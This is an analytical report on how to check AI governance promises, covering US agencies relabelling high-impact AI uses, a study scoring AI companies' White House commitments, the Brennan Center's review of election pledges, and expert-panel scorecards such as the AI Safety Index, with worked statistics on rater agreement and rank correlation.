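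ICE retired Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond. It also retired a résumé screening tool that it had introduced only in January. FedScoop's account gives no official reason for either decision, so neither can be credited to the deadline without more evidence.

Other changes allowed systems to continue with fewer safeguards on record. ICE moved a licence plate tool back to the pilot stage, although the department had listed it as operational since September 2025. ICE gave no reason and deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in progress". Customs and Border Protection also downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explanation and erased safeguard information it had supplied. The department did explain why it downgraded a visa database, which it described as an advanced search function that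 was not a principal basis for any decision.

### Correction or escape

A relabelled use may be an honest correction. OMB accepts that AI can form part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the decision, so an agency that labelled cautiously at first would expect to lower some labels after a closer look. The two uses relabelled at the Department of Energy were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the one at the EPA was a records management system. Such general office software may well have no significant effect on anyone's rights or safety. By autumn 2025 the Energy Department had also set up a working group and a checklist for classifying its AI, so some changes were to be expected.

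The less charitable explanation is that an agency could not finish the safeguards and changed the label to avoid them. The timing fits this explanation, because relabelling in April removed a requirement just as it came due. Friedler told FedScoop that the phrase "principal basis" may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process at all.

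The number of downgrades does not show whether agencies are relabeling AI uses to avoid the safeguards. Among the uses that Brookings could match between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, 175 kept a high-risk label, 32 lost it and eight gained one. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. But the government changed its criteria between the two inventories, which could explain some of the downgrades. An analysis in Just Security also found that Homeland Security had interpreted "principal basis" narrowly under the previous memo, which suggests that narrow readings are as much an established habit as a last-minute way to avoid the safeguards before the 2026 deadline.

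Evidence about the particular system is more useful.

| Evidence | Suggests a correction | Suggests an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Specific to the system and dated before the label changed | Missing, generic or written afterwards |
| Daily use | Staff check the output against other information | Staff act on the output with little checking |
| Similar systems | The agency gives them all the same label | Only those with unfinished safeguards get a lower label |
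| Existing safeguards | The agency keeps them | The agency drops them and keeps using the system |

Daily use matters most, because it determines whether the label is right. In an August 2026 memo on hiring, covered by FedScoop, the Office of Personnel Management reasoned that AI output is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. An auditor could test for this by checking how long officials spend on each case and how often they reject the AI's advice. If they accept 99 out of 100 recommendations within seconds, the claim of independent review is doubtful. A high acceptance rate could also mean that the AI is accurate, so the auditor might add some cases with known errors and see whether officials catch them.

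An agency that deletes safeguards from its reporting may have abandoned them or may only have stopped reporting them. If it had tested a system and only corrected the system's label, it would have little reason to hide the test. But agencies do not have to report safeguards for uses that are not high-impact, so a clerk might routinely clear the fields. Asking Customs and Border Protection for the original assessment of its traveller tool, and whether staff still follow the safeguards in it, would help to show which explanation is right.

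### Warning signs

Identical text is a reason to look more closely at a plan. The Energy Department described its barriers to using AI in almost the same words in its 2024 and 2025 plans, and FedScoop found similar repetition at the General Services Administration and Veterans Affairs. The barriers may not have changed, since problems with old data systems can last for years. Repeated headings are even weaker evidence of nominal compliance. Stanford HAI found the same detailed wording in 11 of the 2024 plans, but it came from OMB's template. Repetition is more suspicious where the facts should differ, for example when an agency gives the same reason for downgrading systems that do unrelated jobs.

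Changes that cluster around a deadline should also be examined, but their direction matters more than their timing, because deadlines exist partly to make people finish work. A burst of completed tests in late March would suggest that the deadline was working. If many systems were instead given lower risk labels at that point, a reviewer would need to see the written reasons.

The most informative sign of nominal compliance is a label that does not fit the system's described use. FedScoop reported that Homeland Security classed a tool called Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement as not high-impact because its outputs were limited to standardised address data. But the tool also helps deportation officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. If officers use it to choose whom to arrest, an address could have a very significant effect. According to Brookings,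 one Justice Department office classed a tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend as high-impact, while another classed what appears to be the same tool as not high-impact. One of those labels is wrong unless the two offices use the predictions differently.

Agencies can also mislabel systems that are missing from their public inventories. The SBA was testing a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans, and its inspector general believed this was a high-impact use. FedScoop reported in September 2026 that managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. OMB requires agencies to presume that detecting fraud against government services is high-impact. The project might still have qualified for the pilot exemption with the right certification. But the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had left the project out of its inventory, so it took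 an investigator with access to the managers to find out how they had classified it.

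## Scoring companies against their White House promises

No inspector general can question AI companies' managers, and the commitments the companies made to the White House in 2023 did not assign anyone to check compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 signatories on what each had published by December 31, 2024. On average, they passed 53 percent of the tests, with scores ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. A company could lose a point by doing nothing or by doing the work without publishing evidence of it, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a company did little.

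### Turning eight promises into 480 scores

The White House text mixes specific actions with general aims and does not define how much a company must do to keep a promise. Wang and colleagues divided its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting a passage from the text. They drew four indicators from one passage, in which companies promise in general terms to strengthen their trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, improve privacy and protect children.

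The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores. They gave a company 1 if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 if they found no documents or only inadequate ones. For indicators about a particular model, they examined the company's flagship, partly because the September 2023 version of the commitments refers to each company's most advanced model.

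The researchers read companies' blog posts, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search service to find documents they had missed. They excluded news reports, leaks and outside analysis. This rule treats companies equally, but it lets each company control its score through what it publishes, even when outside evidence contradicts its account. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* repeated a whistleblower's claim that OpenAI had rushed through internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. The claim could not affect OpenAI's score, and OpenAI passed the indicator for internal testing based on its own report about a later model, o1.

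| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92 percent |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 7 | 64 percent |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55 percent |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53 percent |
| Test models internally and with outsiders | 3 | 35 percent |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35 percent |
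| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | 2 | 34 percent |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 23 percent |

Every indicator counts equally towards a company's total, so the commitment on public reporting has more than three times the influence of the one on outsiders' reports of flaws. If each commitment counted equally instead, the average score would fall to 49 percent and Microsoft would overtake Google for third place. OpenAI would still be first and Apple last.

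The six highest-scoring companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the ten non-members. A small part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because the researchers accepted membership as proof that a company shares information with its competitors and belongs to a forum that circulates sensitive information about risks. Without those two indicators, the averages would be 73 and 42 percent.

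Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed that September, at 69 percent compared with 45 percent. But six of the seven July signatories were the future Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 percent, which suggests that signing early mattered less than whatever the Forum's members have in common. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the July signatories' existing business practices. If so, their high scores partly reflect promises that were easy for them to keep.

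### How far the two scorers agreed

Two of the four authors scored every indicator independently, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6 percent). Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", but two people scoring at random would also agree fairly often. All four then discussed the other 117 scores until they settled on a final score for each.

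Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. It takes the amount by which the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, exceeds the agreement expected by chance, p<sub>e</sub>, and divides it by the largest amount possible:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. To estimate it here, suppose each scorer passed 53.3 percent of the indicators, the final pass rate. By chance, both would pass the same indicator 28.4 percent of the time (0.533²) and both would fail it 21.8 percent of the time (0.467²), so they would agree 50.2 percent of the time. With observed agreement of 75.6 percent, kappa is (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51. By a common rule of thumb, this is "moderate" agreement, and values above 0.6 are "substantial."

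The estimate does not depend heavily on the scorers' assumed pass rates. If both had passed 60 percent of the indicators in the first round, kappa would be 0.49.

The average company had about seven disputed indicators, together worth 24 percentage points. That is enough to make close rankings unreliable, such as OpenAI's lead of three indicators over Microsoft. Apple finished 21 indicators behind OpenAI, which is too large a gap for a few disputed scores to explain. The researchers also refined their criteria as they scored, which may have caused some of the disagreement. Two new scorers using the finished criteria might agree more often.

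### Averages that need adjusting

The 92 percent average for marking AI-generated content is misleading because the researchers automatically gave half of the companies full marks on all four indicators, as their flagship models did not produce audio or images. The other eight companies averaged 84 percent, excluding an automatic pass that Amazon received for audio. Apple accounted for most of the shortfall. It scored zero because it had said it intended to label AI-generated images but had not shown that it was doing so.

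The study gives two averages for the protection of model weights, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the main text. The results table contains 11 passes out of 48 scores (three indicators for each of 16 companies), which is 22.9 percent. Three of those passes belong to Palantir, a data analysis company that the researchers passed automatically because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. If Palantir scores zero instead, eight passes remain, or 17 percent.

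The abstract probably reflects an earlier round of scoring, before Palantir received its automatic passes. The paper still lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero on this commitment and says that no company received full marks, although its table shows that Palantir did. Excluding Palantir makes more sense than either version and gives 8 out of 45, or 18 percent. The change in Palantir's score, together with a disputed point for the data company Scale AI, may explain why Wang and colleagues give an overall average of 52 percent in the abstract on the conference website and 53 percent in the paper.

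Even 18 percent is hard to interpret, because the White House text concerns "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and Meta and Stability AI, which both scored zero, let anyone download the weights of their flagship models. Those companies may have other models to protect, but the researchers examined one from each company whose weights were already public.

Without the 36 automatic passes, the companies passed 220 of the 444 indicators that applied to them, or 49.5 percent. Excluding these passes affects individual companies' scores more than the average. Palantir's score falls from the 47 percent in the table to 30 percent, or seven of the 23 indicators that applied to it. That puts it below Adobe, which had no automatic passes and stays at 37 percent.

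The average score for outside reports of flaws is too low, for a different reason. Companies agreed either to set up a bug bounty for their AI, which pays outsiders who report problems, or to include AI in an existing bounty. The researchers scored each option as a separate indicator, so five companies that did only one received half marks for a promise they had arguably kept in full. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the promise, and the average rises from 34 to 50 percent.

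### Whether silence is a broken promise

A company with a low score could object that it promised to act, not to publish evidence that it had. It may have done the work privately and had good reasons not to disclose it. On this view, the study measures disclosure, and a zero does not show that a company broke its promise.

Wang and colleagues accept the objection's premise that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. That commitment, the easiest for outsiders to check, has seven of the 30 indicators and accounts for 40 of the study's 224 zeros. In those 40 cases, failing to publish was itself a failure to do what the company promised, if the researchers read the documents correctly. OpenAI, the highest-scoring company, lost two points on this commitment because the researchers judged that it had not fully described o1's limitations or listed appropriate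 uses for its models.

Several other promises are difficult to fulfil in secret. People can't claim a reward they don't know about, and a public education programme needs people to attend. However, Anthropic, Inflection and Cohere all ran bug bounties that were open only to people they invited. Anthropic and Inflection passed, but Cohere failed because it had published too little about its programme.

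The objection also depends on companies having done unpublished work, and there is some evidence that they had. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signatories in December 2024 what they had done to keep their promises. The published file of replies, which opens with Amazon's (Schrantz, 2025), contains several claims that do not match the study's scores.

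| Company | Score in the study | What the company told the Brennan Center |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0 of 3 for protecting weights | It encrypts its weights and lets only authorised staff handle them, after extra background checks |
| Stability AI | 0 for internal testing | It set up an internal programme to attack its own models in June 2024 |
| Amazon | 0 for external testing | It worked with other companies on tests for risks such as chemical and biological weapons |
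| Palantir | 0 for including AI in its bug bounty | Its bounty covers all its infrastructure and software |
| Inflection | 4 of 4 for marking AI-generated content | It has no formal watermarking system yet |

Most of these replies arrived in January 2025, after the study's deadline, and nobody verified them. Some would not have earned a point anyway. Stability AI, for example, did not say whether its internal tests covered national security, which the criteria require. Amazon's zero is harder to defend, because the researchers recorded finding no relevant evidence of external testing but noted under another indicator that Amazon reported using it. Inflection's last entry could instead make the company look better than it was, since a reader who saw only the perfect score might think Inflection had built a watermarking system.

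The case for secrecy is strongest for model weight security, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. But a company can disclose that it has a programme to detect insider threats without explaining how it works. Anthropic did so, and was the only company to earn that point on the evidence.

#### The researchers' reply

Wang and colleagues argue that public disclosure is a fair standard because the companies made their promises publicly and have often spoken in favour of transparency. They also point out that at least one company passed each indicator on weight security, so others could probably publish more without making their models less safe.

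This is a good argument for asking companies to disclose more, but missing evidence does not show that a company broke its promise. The abstract blurs this distinction when it describes "systemically poor performance" on weight security. The evidence supports only the claim that most companies published little about how they protected their weights.

Silence can still be evidence of inaction, and it is stronger evidence when a company would be likely to publicise the work. Suppose that half of all companies have a bug bounty and that 90 percent of those advertise it. A company that never mentions a bounty then has only a 9 percent chance of having one. Suppose also that half of all companies have a programme against insider threats, but only 30 percent of those mention it publicly. A company that never mentions a programme then has a 41 percent chance of having one. These numbers are invented,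 but they illustrate why a zero for a bounty is better evidence of inaction than a zero for insider threats, even though each lowers a company's score by one point.

If all 184 zeros outside the public reporting commitment count as unverified, the overall pass rate could be anywhere from 53 to 92 percent. The upper figure is too high, because some zeros rest on evidence that a company had not acted. Apple, for example, had expanded its bug bounty but had not included its AI systems. The true rate could also be below 53 percent, because that figure includes the automatic passes and relies on companies' own descriptions of their work.

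### Scoring a promise to "protect children"

The child protection commitment shows how vague wording can force a checker to score generously. The White House text does not specify what companies should protect children from, or how. Trying to stop models from producing images of child sexual abuse could reasonably count, and so could restricting young children's use of a chatbot. Wang and colleagues therefore gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, such as working with Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual exploitation. Eleven of the 16 companies received the point.

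Meta was one of the companies that received the point for protecting children, because it worked with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The researchers also noted that Meta's platforms use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message and so prevents the detection of child exploitation. In the same sentence of the commitments, however, companies also promise to advance privacy, which encryption does. A checker cannot tell from the text how a company should balance the two, so counting Meta's partnerships and ignoring its encryption was at least a rule the researchers could apply consistently.

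Companies can also earn credit for old work under this kind of scoring. Salesforce passed the child protection indicator for its role in a task force, based on a source from 2019, four years before the company signed. Meta earned two points under another commitment for projects on climate change and AI education that it had described in 2022. These activities may have continued after Meta signed, but they are not evidence that signing changed anything.

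Vaguely worded commitments could also get low scores, because the researchers had to choose how strict to be. They required any programme that helps citizens understand AI to be ongoing and to cover AI's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact, and no company passed. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers rejected it because they thought its stated purpose covered only what AI can do. Microsoft told the Brennan Center that one recipient had distributed a guide to AI among the 500,000 older adults it serves. Under the child protection standard, both companies would probably have received a point.

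Wang and colleagues question whether such general promises are meaningful. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend tailoring commitments to what each company does, so that a firm that builds no models would not have to promise to protect model weights.

### Asking the companies directly

Other reviewers have tried to get around companies' silence by contacting them. On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found that companies had taken steps on testing, watermarking and safety research, but she found less evidence of progress on sharing information, encouraging outsiders to report flaws and reporting publicly.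 The Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago* (2024), adds that it was unclear what the commitments themselves had changed.

These results broadly agree with the later scores, although the two reviews used different evidence. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring because companies supplied the evidence for both, and a company that exaggerated its testing in a blog post would probably exaggerate it to a reporter too.

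Asking a company directly can sometimes settle a question that a document search leaves open. The White House text specifically mentions testing whether a model can copy itself. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Meta did this. When Transformer asked, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company did not test specifically for self-replication, but said that it did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own.

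Transformer also quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, who thought most companies were technically keeping most of their promises, but often weakly. He said OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks because they believed it had expanded the bounty to include them. OpenAI might have changed its rules between the two reviews, but the source Wang and colleagues cite dates from 2023, before Stein-Perlman's criticism. Resolving the disagreement would require a dated copy of the rules and, ideally, a list of the reports OpenAI had paid for.

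#### The Brennan Center's review of election promises

The Brennan Center asked companies about their White House commitments but published ratings only for a different set of promises. In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord in Munich on preventing deceptive AI content in elections. A year later, the centre's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what they had reported. The signatories had been given three opportunities to describe their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, an update on the accord's website and the centre's request.

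Whether companies responded seems to have depended partly on who asked. Eighty-five percent of the companies gave Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, at least some information, but only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Its request came last, so some companies may have felt they had already answered. Across the three opportunities, companies addressed an average of 66 percent of the accord's eight commitments.

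For each commitment, the Brennan Center judged whether a company's own account showed that it had met the promise fully, partly or not at all (*How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI*, 2025). It did not check the companies' claims. Nearly two-thirds of the "not met" ratings were given because companies never submitted reports, so those ratings are weak evidence of what the companies did. But failing to report was harder to excuse here than under the White House commitments, because transparency to the public was one of the accord's eight promises.

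When a promise did not apply to a company, the centre marked it "not applicable" instead of giving the company an automatic pass, which was a better approach than Wang and colleagues took. For example, Arm designs computer processors and has no platform on which to moderate election content, so it received no credit for that promise.

But the ratings also depended on how much detail a company's staff put in their answers. In its update for the accord's website, Google said only in general terms that it supported media literacy, and the centre judged that it had partly met its promise to educate the public. In its letter to Warner, Google described a €25 million investment and other specific projects, and received the top rating for the same promise. The centre used the better of the two ratings in its combined results. This was fair to Google, but a smaller company with nobody to write a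 detailed answer could have done similar work and been rated lower.

Companies can also present ordinary business as a kept promise. In its reply about the White House commitments, OpenAI listed stories about customers such as the job site Indeed and the drug company Moderna under its promise to help citizens understand AI. Meta claimed it had kept its promise to share information by publishing documents about its models. Wang and colleagues rejected that claim because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. An independent scorer with fixed criteria can reject such claims, but a reviewer who accepts companies' accounts has to judge them by how specific they sound.

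#### Updating the scores

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part and what they changed as a result. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its actions to its promises. The page saves a checker from guessing which documents are relevant, though it does not prove that Anthropic kept its promises.

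The study scored companies as they were at the end of 2024, and the models it examined, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old. Other scorecards, including the AI Safety Index, use their own criteria, so a change in a company's grade there would not show whether it was keeping its White House promises better. Wang and colleagues published their search tools and the reason for every score, so someone could apply the same 30 indicators to newer models. A useful update would mark which promises are inapplicable and distinguish evidence of inaction from a lack of evidence.

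## Grading companies by expert panel

Wang and colleagues scored companies on whether they did what they had promised. Other reviewers judge companies by an outside standard, such as expert opinion or safety practice in other industries. Companies may never have promised to meet that standard, so they can do well in one kind of review and poorly in the other.

xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and eventually did. But a panel of experts gave it a D for safety frameworks and an F overall in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also received an F, although it never signed the Seoul commitments and so had no promise there to break.

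### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the summer 2026 edition of its Index in July. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from company documents, research papers, news reports and test results. They also sent each company a survey of about 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

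The staff sorted the evidence into 37 indicators across six domains. Each indicator in the Index is a set of facts about a company, with no fixed scoring rule. Seven outside experts on AI safety and governance read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

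| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
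| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

A C+ starts at 2.3 and a D- at 0.7, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. One passage in the report gives OpenAI a C+, but this contradicts the report's table.

The three leading companies did best at sharing information and worst at existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The other six failed that domain. The reviewers judged whether any company had a credible plan and concluded that none did, so these grades do not mean that the companies broke promises.

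Current harms is the only domain in which Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud beat Meta. Grades in this domain depend less on policy documents than grades in the other domains, and more on safety test results and public incidents. Alibaba's models did better in the tests than reviewers expected, while one reviewer cited Meta's record on child safety. A company that publishes little can therefore do fairly well when reviewers look at how its products behave.

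In the risk assessment domain, a company can keep a promise and still be criticised on the same subject. OpenAI promised the White House that outsiders would test its models before release. In its survey answers, it said that outside safety tests had finished only after many of its staff were using the model. This is compatible with the promise, which concerns release. But the Future of Life Institute recommends evaluating the risks before broad internal use, and OpenAI acknowledged that a model with strong hacking abilities could cause harm inside the company.

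### Promises among the indicators

Five of the 37 indicators cover voluntary commitments, but only one measures whether a company kept a promise. The other four record whether it reported to a G7 transparency scheme, signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, answered the institute's survey, and endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. Signing a code creates a commitment but is not evidence that the company carried it out.

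Several other indicators cover subjects in the White House commitments, including outside testing, bug bounties and watermarks. Reviewers judged these practices without asking whether the company had promised them. Some reviewers did criticise companies for weakening their pledges to pause development.

The one indicator that tests a promise concerns the Seoul commitments. The table shows each company's record on it beside its grade for safety frameworks.

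| Company | Framework promised in Seoul | Implementation, according to the grading sheet | Safety frameworks grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Substantial | B- |
| OpenAI | Published | In progress | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Published | In progress | C |
| Meta | Published | Substantial | C- |
| xAI | Published | In progress | D |
| Z.ai | Not published | None stated | D- |
| Mistral | Not published | None stated | F |
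| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Not applicable | D- |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Not applicable | F |

Z.ai broke its promise to publish a framework, while Alibaba Cloud made no such promise. Both received a D-, and their overall scores differ by only 0.01. Similar grades are reasonable for grading safety, since neither company has a published framework, but a measure of whether companies keep their promises would need to treat them differently.

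The implementation column is weak evidence. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Anthropic and Meta both chose the survey answer "substantially implemented". Companies choosing that answer were asked to name any parts they had not yet carried out, but neither named any in its published answers, so outsiders do not know which safeguards to ask about.

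Google DeepMind told the institute that its framework was "fully implemented", but the reviewers' grading sheet lists it as in progress. The sheet may repeat an older answer, or the staff may have doubted the new one. The published survey also appears to contain a copying error. OpenAI's listed answer about last-minute changes to a model matches Google DeepMind's word for word and refers to "3.1 Pro", a Google model. The reviewers also received the survey results, so they could have noticed both problems, but readers cannot tell whether either affected a grade.

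### What confidential grades conceal

The institute names its reviewers but keeps their individual grades confidential, which probably helps them be frank about companies they may deal with professionally. It also prevents outsiders from measuring how closely the reviewers agreed, which is possible for the two scorers in the White House study.

The institute also does not say how many reviewers graded each domain. If there were four and one of them raised a company's grade by a full letter, the domain average would rise by 0.25 points and the overall score by about 0.04. That would move OpenAI from a C to a C+ and nearly move xAI from an F to a D-. Outsiders cannot check whether a single strict or lenient reviewer decided either grade.

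The weight each reviewer gave to each factor is also unknown. One may have based a governance grade mainly on a company's legal structure, and another on how it treats whistleblowers. The published comments show that reviewers disagreed at least once about how to treat missing evidence. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate in governance, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies. All three received an F, but the comments do not show how much of that grade reflects missing information and how much reflects known faults.

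Changes over time are also hard to interpret without individual reviewers' grades. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, but over the same period the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. Individual grades would let an analyst limit the comparison to reviewers who took part in both editions. The institute does publish the evidence it gave the panel, so other experts could grade the same material and see how closely their results matched.

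### The institute's own position

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the kind of regulation that many AI companies oppose. Its president, Max Tegmark, complained in the press release for the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), that US AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants". The same web page lists the statement against superintelligence among the institute's projects and links to news of its multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, launched in February 2026.

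Using outside reviewers reduces the risk that the Future of Life Institute's own views determine the grades. The reviewers volunteered, according to a two-page summary by the institute, but the institute chose them, selected the indicators and assembled the evidence. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that also campaigns for AI regulation. This does not make her grades wrong, but a company that lobbies against new rules could fairly ask whether a panel with more sceptics of regulation would have given it the same grade.

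Two of the ten information-sharing indicators give companies credit for cooperating with the institute itself, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing its statement on superintelligence. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, these two would make up about 3 percent of a company's overall score. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, but the company still received a D for information sharing, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did neither.

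The five companies that answered the survey also received the five highest overall scores. Their answers may have given reviewers more practices to credit, or companies with better practices may have been more willing to describe them.

### Other scorecards

#### Trackers of the Seoul promise

The simplest alternative to a panel is to check whether each company that signed the Seoul commitments published a framework by February 2025, but trackers disagree even on this. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that month that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every component of the commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, includes Meta and xAI among twelve companies with published policies, though it marks xAI's as a draft.

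These results are compatible because The Midas Project checked the whole promise, including what a framework has to contain, while METR listed the documents that existed. A reader using a tracker to find out whether Meta kept its Seoul promise therefore needs to check which part of the promise the tracker covers.

#### SaferAI's ratings of the frameworks

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, examined what the twelve published frameworks commit companies to do. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), used 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored three of the four dimensions, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more then reviewed all the scores. Unlike the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI published a score, a quotation and a reason for each of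 its 780 judgements.

The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. All twelve companies had kept the promise to publish, so each would have received full marks on a tracker that checked only for publication. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is aspirational, because the older industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that adopted its peers' best provision for each criterion would score 51 percent, so most could do much better using provisions that already exist.

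These scores measure the strength of the written commitments, not whether companies follow them. For example, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report those results.

The ratings can still help someone who checks promises. Stelling and colleagues gave less credit for vague phrases such as "we may consider" than for firm ones such as "we will", so a low score often means there is less to check. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24 percent, but this result needs extra caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework. The study discloses this, and others can check the score against the published reasons.

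#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, whose authors include researchers at Stanford, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data, the computing power used in training, and what happens after release.

The researchers changed the indicators for the 2025 edition and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages are not directly comparable. Comparing a single company's scores removes the effect of the new entrants but not of the new indicators. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. To find out how much of this drop came from Meta's own behaviour, someone would have to score both years on the unchanged indicators.

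Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) used reports that seven companies submitted on their own models and reports that the Stanford team prepared for the other six. In either case, the score measures openness rather than safety, so a company could score well by fully describing poor safeguards.

### Whether the scorecards agree

If different methods rank companies in the same order, that might be a reason to trust the methods. Four companies appear in both the White House study and the 2026 Index, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one.

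| Company | Rank of the four in the White House study | Rank of the four in the 2026 Index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 |

Kendall's rank correlation measures this kind of agreement. It takes every possible pair of companies, subtracts the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order (D) from the number they put in the same order (C), and divides by the total number of pairs:

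τ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four companies make six pairs. Five pairs keep their order and only OpenAI and Anthropic switch, so τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

This level of agreement is weak evidence because it covers only four companies. Four companies can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those rankings differ from a given ranking in the order of at most one pair. Two unrelated rankings would therefore agree at least this well about 17 percent of the time.

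The White House ranking is also uncertain, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google finished within three indicators of one another. Changing a few disputed scores could put those three in any order, and with Meta still last, τ could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

The evidence dates are 17 months apart, long enough for companies to replace their models and rewrite their policies. A swap could mean that the methods disagree or that one company overtook the other. The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) is closer in time to the White House study and ranks the four companies in the same order as the 2026 edition, so τ is again 0.67. This makes it less likely that the time gap caused the swap. But the two editions share an organiser and most of their indicators, so they aren't independent confirmations.

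SaferAI's ratings allow a slightly larger comparison, covering the five companies that appear in both its study and the 2026 Index. Only Meta and Google DeepMind change places, which gives a τ of 0.8. SaferAI put Meta ahead by one percentage point because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release. The two sets of ratings aren't independent either, since the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain. Some of the documents had also changed, including Anthropic's framework, which the Index panel considered in a newer version than the one SaferAI rated.

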